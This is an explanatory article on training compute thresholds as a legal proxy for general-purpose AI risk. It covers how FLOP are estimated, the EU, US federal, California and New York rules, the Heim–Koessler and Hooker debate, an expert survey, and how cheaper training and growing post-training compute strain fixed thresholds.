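# Training compute thresholds as a proxy for the risk of general-purpose AI

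## What is a training compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train an AI model, fixed in a law or policy, above which the model's developer takes on extra duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York chose 10^26, as did the US federal government in an order that lasted just under fifteen months. All of these rules mainly target general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots.

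How well training compute indicates danger is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), a survey of the evidence to which 96 experts contributed, describes compute thresholds as "an unreliable proxy for risk". It also notes that compute is easy to measure, is relevant to many different risks, and is known to developers long before any harm occurs (Section 3.1). The report found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or how likely the harms from general-purpose AI are (Section 3.3), which helps explain why governments use a proxy.

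A year later, in the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added a reason to doubt thresholds. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that extra compute. They write only that such advances "may challenge" the thresholds, which extends the earlier judgement without overturning it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend thresholds, concede in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect proxy. They want it used only as an inexpensive initial filter to select models for closer examination.

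### Counting the operations

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, traditionally the stage that uses the most compute, the developer has the model predict text or other data and corrects the parameters to improve its predictions. The text comes in tokens, short chunks that are often parts of words. Post-training then adds fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference is the computation a finished model performs each time someone uses it. FLOP here means a total number of operations, not FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

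For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate pre-training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4.

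Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American threshold.

Some newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N in the formula has to be the number of parameters used per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would raise the estimate to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

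One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for other chips to finish, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable estimate of their actual speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same cluster would need almost ten months to reach 10^26.

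*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods. It warns that complex architectures make training compute harder to estimate and that a declared figure is difficult to verify. The difficulty of verification matters because regulators mostly rely on developers' own calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that jurisdictions have this reliance on self-reporting in common.

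### Where the numbers came from

In July 2023, before any government had adopted the figure, Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP in *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of a threshold that could provide a simple legal definition of models that might have dangerous capabilities. President Biden's order used the same number three months later. The timing suggests that the paper influenced the order, but doesn't prove it.

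European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that this would capture the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold was just below the best model of the day and the American threshold was about five times that model's compute. The Europeans wanted to cover models already on sale and the Americans the next generation, but nobody had measured a jump in danger at either threshold.

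The thresholds in proposals for international agreements on AI are generally lower, and therefore stricter, than those in national law, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

### The European Union

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Two compute figures matter under the Act, but only the higher one appears in its text.

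The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the number as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, which by the formula above means about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers in this wider group must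 produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The higher figure identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which in principle officials assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. But under Article 51(2), any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, so nobody has to test it first.

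A model below the threshold can also enter the category. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria, and *Recital 111*, part of the legislators' explanatory note, lists the main ones: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

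*Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, requires a provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. A company that has firmly planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot wait for the run to finish before notifying the Commission. *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the notification includes the compute estimate and the method behind it.

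The provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under Article 52(2), it has to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the category. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself. Companies whose models it has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if they give new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category.

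Classification gives the provider four main duties under *Article 55*, which activeMind.legal reproduces. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Free and open-source models are otherwise exempt from some transparency rules, but they lose that exemption once classified.

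Computation beyond pre-training also counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Some inference therefore counts as training. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so using a 405-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training data adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2% of what Llama 3.1 needed for pre-training. Reinforcement learning before release also counts, although Epoch AI warns in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that a plain sum of the stages may become a worse guide to capability.

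A developer can distil a large model, training a small one on its outputs, or quantise it, storing its parameters with fewer digits. Either step takes little compute. In discussing the 10^23 test, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the guidelines also count the original model's compute, so a small variant of a qualifying model remains a general-purpose model.

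The rule is more generous to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original compute and the model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Very few fine-tuning projects use close to either amount.

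Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. It can do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. As of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, it had not changed the threshold from 10^25. The rules apply only from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, but newer models have no such grace period (European Commission, 2025). Since the summer of 2026, companies that build on a general-purpose model have also been able to complain formally about its provider, through a process the European Commission set out in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

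### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the 10^26 threshold more narrowly. It required a company training a model above the threshold to tell the federal government about its training plans, the security around the model's parameters, and the results of its safety tests. The reporting rule did not require the company to reduce any risk it found. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU Act mentions only floating-point operations. The difference could matter for developers who do part of their training in integer arithmetic to save time and energy.

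The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. These specialised models need far less compute than a chatbot and might still help someone design a pathogen, so a single threshold for all models would have missed them. The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and network connections above 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

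President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, another federal rule, the AI Diffusion Framework for export controls, issued that same month, also used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that framework too.

States also adopted the figure. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. SB 53 is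 therefore more explicit about post-training than the federal order.

Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 does not let regulators designate a model below the compute threshold. Changing that threshold takes a new statute, although a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year.

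The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million, which a threshold based only on the new model's training compute would miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

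## Is training compute a good first test of risk?

All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is likely to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of this assumption, though a cautious one, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. In their account, more training compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Whether a crude proxy is good enough depends on how a law uses it.

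### From compute to risk

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have compared the loss of many models with their training compute and found regular curves, called scaling laws. In the simplest version, loss falls as a power of compute:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point.

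The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although performance sometimes improved again in even larger models. Heim and Koessler point out that the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a mathematics test gives credit only for exact answers, a model whose answers get steadily closer will score zero until it gets one exactly right.

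Whether a model's capabilities lead to harm depends largely on how many people are willing and able to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions handle emergencies. The same model could therefore pose more risk in one year than in another.

Compute can be a weak proxy for risk even if all three correlations are fairly strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 0.8 and that compute affects risk only through loss and capability. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

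### The case for using it anyway

Heim and Koessler still prefer compute to any other first test, and they list six features in its favour. Compute roughly tracks risk. It is easy to measure, and the result is a single number that does not go out of date the way benchmarks do. It is also harder to evade than a benchmark. Using less compute with a given training method produces a weaker model, but a developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker overall.

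Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they know how much compute a run will use before it starts. A regulator can then ask them to protect the model from theft while it is still in training. Outsiders can also verify the amount, since a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the data or the model's design. Finally, compute rises with the developer's budget, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and academics. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff costs.

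Timing is probably the most important of these advantages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A rule based on tested ability cannot impose any duty until there is a model to test.

Given these strengths and weaknesses, Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences. In their view, a company that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow a few precautions from the start, such as tight security, if the company can drop them once tests show little danger.

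They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a thorough assessment only if it does. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute. For instance, whether hiring software discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

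*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in 2024 by the newsletter Transformer, argues that without some filter, governments would have to demand expensive risk tests of every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, at a price many start-ups could not pay.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known critique. It concludes that thresholds as implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker wrote it while she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere also published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company builds models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that does not make the arguments wrong.

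She first argues that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. Models' ability to write computer code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a whole training run. A government can't use these curves to determine the compute level at which a model could help someone build a weapon.

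Heim and Koessler concede nearly all of this. They answer that a filter needs only a general tendency for larger runs to produce more capable models, and does not have to forecast when a given ability will appear. For pre-training, that tendency still has support. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

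That later stage can have a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which takes the figures from Kaplan's post. The difference arose after pre-training. This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute.

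#### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker cites the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models by their average benchmark score. Over two years, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Small models also overtook much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

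These results are now dated. Hooker also compares the models by parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers trained theirs on about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times the compute. Llama was still the better model, so Hooker's point stands in a weaker form.

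Both models were also well below 10^25 FLOP. Transformer replied that, whatever happens among smaller models, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, a filter aimed at the largest training runs will catch them. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024.

#### Equal compute, unequal danger

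A compute threshold treats two models alike if they took the same number of operations to train, even if one then received thorough safety training and the other received none. Cohere extends the argument to where a model is used, arguing that a language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. The primer compares measuring AI risk by compute to measuring electrical risk by wattage, since the same wattage might supply a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

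This objection is decisive against using compute as a final measure of risk, but much weaker against using it as a filter. An evaluator who receives both models can find out which one refuses dangerous requests. The safer model is also worth examining, because anyone who obtains its parameters may be able to undo the safety training with a little fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would regulate the hospital's use of AI directly, whatever the model's compute.

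The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that both problems already exist in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler are concerned with large-scale harm to society, such as automated hacking. Hooker asks governments to state which risks a threshold is meant to catch, which seems reasonable because nobody can judge how well a threshold works without knowing its purpose.

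#### Numbers without a justification

Hooker writes that no law with a compute threshold includes a reason for using 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She contrasts this with the thresholds doctors use for diabetes or low birth weight, which are based on stable and well-studied distributions. The distribution of compute used for AI models is heavily skewed and changes quickly.

Cohere quotes the European Commission's rationale that the most advanced models were not yet understood well enough and could pose systemic risks. Heim and Koessler defend the thresholds on similar grounds, since nobody had yet seen what models beyond the 2024 frontier could do. Both arguments rest on ignorance, but it is reasonable for regulators to look hardest at the models they understand least. This justifies setting a threshold near the frontier of the day, but it does not show that models just below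 the threshold are safe.

The two sides nearly agree about specialised models. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the old American threshold for biological models by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds suit biology, because researchers know little about how such models scale and because many more organisations can afford to train them.

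#### What exactly to count

Hooker also objects that the laws define FLOP poorly. For example, it is unclear whether the developer of a mixture-of-experts model should count every expert or only those in use at a given moment. She recommends counting the training of all of them. When the experts train together, that total is the number of operations the hardware performed, and clear wording in the law can resolve the ambiguity.

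Training compute is harder to count when models are combined. A company may train several models separately and merge them into an "ensemble", or arrange models in a sequence so that each works on the output of the one before. It may also give a model tools and let it work with other models. Each component can fall below the threshold while the whole system is highly capable. Cohere notes that adding up the compute of all the components, however, may exaggerate the risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there was no standard method of measurement and no agreed boundary between a model and a system. They consider the finer details of counting unimportant when the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That argument works well for small measurement errors, but it does not address systems made of many modest models.

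### How much of the critique survives?

Heim and Koessler's general reply is that Hooker misdescribes both the regulations and the function that thresholds serve in them. This is partly right, because she describes a policy that equates compute with a model's "propensity for harm", while the American order mainly required companies to report. But she also acknowledges that crossing a threshold leads to reporting and scrutiny. The EU's threshold does more than select models for examination, because it also brings duties to reduce risk and maintain cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler accept that these duties may appear to go beyond a filter's proper role, and they want the EU's codes of practice to vary the required safeguards according to what evaluations find.

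If a threshold is only a filter, it can fail by selecting a harmless model (a false positive) or by missing a dangerous one (a false negative).

Evaluation can correct false positives. If tests find little danger, the developer can, under the EU's rules, ask the Commission to release the model from the systemic-risk category. The developer still spends money and time on this process. A threshold may also penalise developers who serve many languages, because, as Hooker points out, each additional language a model covers tends to require more compute. But these burdens are limited, and a government can reduce them by raising the threshold or simplifying the tests.

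If the first filter misses a dangerous model, no later step corrects the error. For example, developers might release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous. If the filter selects 40 models for evaluation, including eight of the dangerous ones, even perfect tests would identify only those eight, because evaluators would never test the other two. These numbers are made up, but any two-stage system has this limitation.

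Most of Hooker's case concerns false positives or the use of compute as a final verdict, so it is a much weaker objection to using compute as a first filter. Her argument about small models still applies. She expects that as they improve, some that deserve an audit will escape one because they fall under the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that developers can get comparable abilities with much less compute through distillation or by reusing existing models. The claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade therefore holds only while the training method stays the same.

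Defenders of thresholds acknowledge that some dangerous models may fall below them. Transformer grants that testing every model might catch some of these, but judges the cost too high. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements made after pre-training. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but subject more harmless ones to testing, so the right level depends on how much worse the first error is than the second. For catastrophic risks, missing a dangerous model seems far worse than testing a harmless one.

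By December 2026, false negatives were a practical concern for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kaplan had just disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability, though the company's very strongest may have used more compute. A filter at 10^26 would therefore have missed some of the models it was meant to select. The EU's lower threshold may still have caught many of them, and the Commission can designate others.

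A filter based on general benchmarks can miss dangerous systems, as can one based on training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, but it also warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on tests of general ability.

### What experts think

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) divides researchers into roughly three camps: those who support compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside measures closer to actual risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the third position. It says compute can be measured in advance and perhaps verified from outside, but advises against using it alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model. *Beyond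 Training* (2026) likewise accepts compute as a useful pre-screen but finds it insufficient for governing what happens after training.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives some idea of how common these views are. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers outside it. Of these, 166 took part in September and October 2024, and 116 completed the questionnaire. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

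The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, with a mean score of 1.20. They agreed less strongly that compute should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny, with a mean of 0.68. Having compute thresholds at all scored only 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds. The experts were more divided on whether to have compute thresholds than on any other of the 98 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.97. A single compute threshold, which is roughly what each law has for general-purpose models, scored −0.53.

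Support for using compute as a filter also differed by employer. Participants in the private sector averaged −0.17, slightly against, and everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of extra scrutiny, which may explain the difference, but the survey did not test this. That explanation also fits poorly with the argument that a compute filter is the option that burdens businesses least.

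When a model crosses a threshold, participants favoured further risk assessment (0.97) over notifying the government (0.65). Overall, their answers are closer to Heim and Koessler's position than to outright rejection, but participants were not very enthusiastic about it.

The survey has limits. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, because the sample was small and the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They thanked Heim and Koessler, among others, for feedback, and the lead author, Jonas Schuett, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler were based when they wrote their paper. Participants also answered in the weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so few can have had much experience with such systems.

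### Training spread over many sites

Verification from outside, one of the six features, works only if someone can see a large training run. A developer could split the run among several data centres so that no single operator sees its full size. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from 2024, raised this objection early. If a rule obliges data centres to identify only the customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to stay anonymous can keep each piece of the run below that amount. The article also acknowledged that splitting a run is difficult, because the sites must constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters and the speed of light limits how fast they can do so.

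Splitting a training run does not change the total number of operations, so the developer's legal duties stay the same, but it does make the run easier to conceal. A large company seems unlikely to do this, since it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Concealment by a hostile state or a secretive group is a more plausible worry.

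In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats distributed training as one of the main ways someone could build a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. He is considering an international ban on large training runs, which would need far stricter checks than a duty to notify. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their permitted size, though a lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it much easier to track. Distributed training therefore weakens outside verification somewhat, and would weaken it much more if dangerous models came to need less compute, because smaller clusters would then be enough.

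## What happens to a fixed threshold as training gets cheaper and models compute more in use?

Models of any given ability take less compute to train each year, because developers keep improving their methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress and credits better training data as well as better algorithms. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a capability that once took C₀ operations will, after t years, take

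C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP will take 10^24 after 2.1 years. With g = 6, the same fall takes 1.3 years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, estimates a factor of about six a year. The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so three years of improvement have already passed.

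| | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Hardware cost of the run | $260,000 | $32,000 |

The costs are scaled down from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, with no adjustment for changes in chip prices. At the faster rate, a capability that took enough training compute to meet the systemic-risk threshold in 2023 now takes less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models of any kind.

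To keep a compute threshold at the same level of capability, legislators have to keep lowering it, and each reduction brings in smaller companies and eventually university groups. The threshold then loses one of its main advantages, which is that it exempts such developers. If legislators keep the number fixed, the models just below it become more capable every year. Raising it along with the largest training runs would keep the list of covered models short, but would exempt even stronger models.

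How the threshold should change depends on the harm it is meant to address. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2026 as it would have been in 2023, unless defences have improved, so concern about such models favours lowering the threshold as training them takes less compute. If the concern is abilities that nobody has yet examined, the threshold can stay near the frontier.

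Legislators can ease the dilemma by combining a lower threshold with a test of company size. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect the company more than most competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. But such a rule would exempt start-ups, which benefit most from cheaper training, even if their models were dangerous.

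The formula is only a rough guide because g is not constant. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Using the Transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute at about 10^15 operations and a 28-fold increase at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 Transformer gives about 91-fold. Davidson (2026) describes the same pattern in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and adds that some methods do harm at small scale. A rate measured on the largest runs may therefore overstate how quickly an old capability becomes affordable to a small developer.

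Other evidence suggests that the fall could be faster. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone else has reached it. At a factor of 60 a year, it would fall tenfold in under seven months. But a comment on the post says that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total compute a capability requires, and that reasoning models have made it a weaker one by moving some of that compute to inference. Part of the apparent saving in training may therefore be offset by more compute when the models are used.

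### Frontier models below the American threshold

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train is the clearest sign so far that a fixed threshold can become outdated. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high and attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, also reports a prediction that, as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

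Even then, compute would still matter to the company. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a threshold that applies to each model separately does not count the compute a company uses for experiments.

Anthropic's figure includes post-training, according to backslashN, as does California's legal total. Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Coverage in Europe is harder to judge, because models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 could be above or below 10^25. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute it used to generate synthetic data, which the EU includes.

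Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be the exceptions. He had earlier guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he lowered the guess after the disclosure. He also reasons that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how one year's improvements could lower the compute needed for a frontier model to the threshold.

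Progress in pre-training may also have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The evaluation group METR analysed the 13 models in the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

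Putting that number into the formula would not show that g has risen sevenfold, because loss can fall through better methods or more compute, and a trend over time does not separate the two. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, much of the acceleration is delayed progress.

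Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Based on the numbers in 机器之心, the loss of its models fell by about 0.02 a year between March 2023 and April 2026. Its released models continued at roughly the same rate until November, but including an unreleased model from that month about doubles the rate. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable, but a sevenfold acceleration seems partly specific to OpenAI.

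### When post-training stops being small

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. They also expected that improvements made after pre-training would not advance a model's capabilities by several generations. Both judgements were reasonable before reasoning models appeared.

The 1% figure is out of date. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 at about $294,000, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million cost of training V3. By December 2025, its post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pre-training for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. These comparisons are partly in money, which may overstate the share of operations. In reinforcement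 learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it.

If a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The model is above the EU's threshold if regulators count both stages and well below it if they follow Heim and Koessler's advice. Counting all the stages, as the EU and California do, now looks like the better rule.

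Growth in reinforcement learning can go unnoticed only up to a point. Its compute could rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute while only doubling the total. A further tenfold increase would raise the total more than fivefold, which would show up under a rule that counts every stage of training. Similarly, according to the forum post that estimates Grok 4's compute, reinforcement learning's rapid catch-up may give progress a one-time boost.

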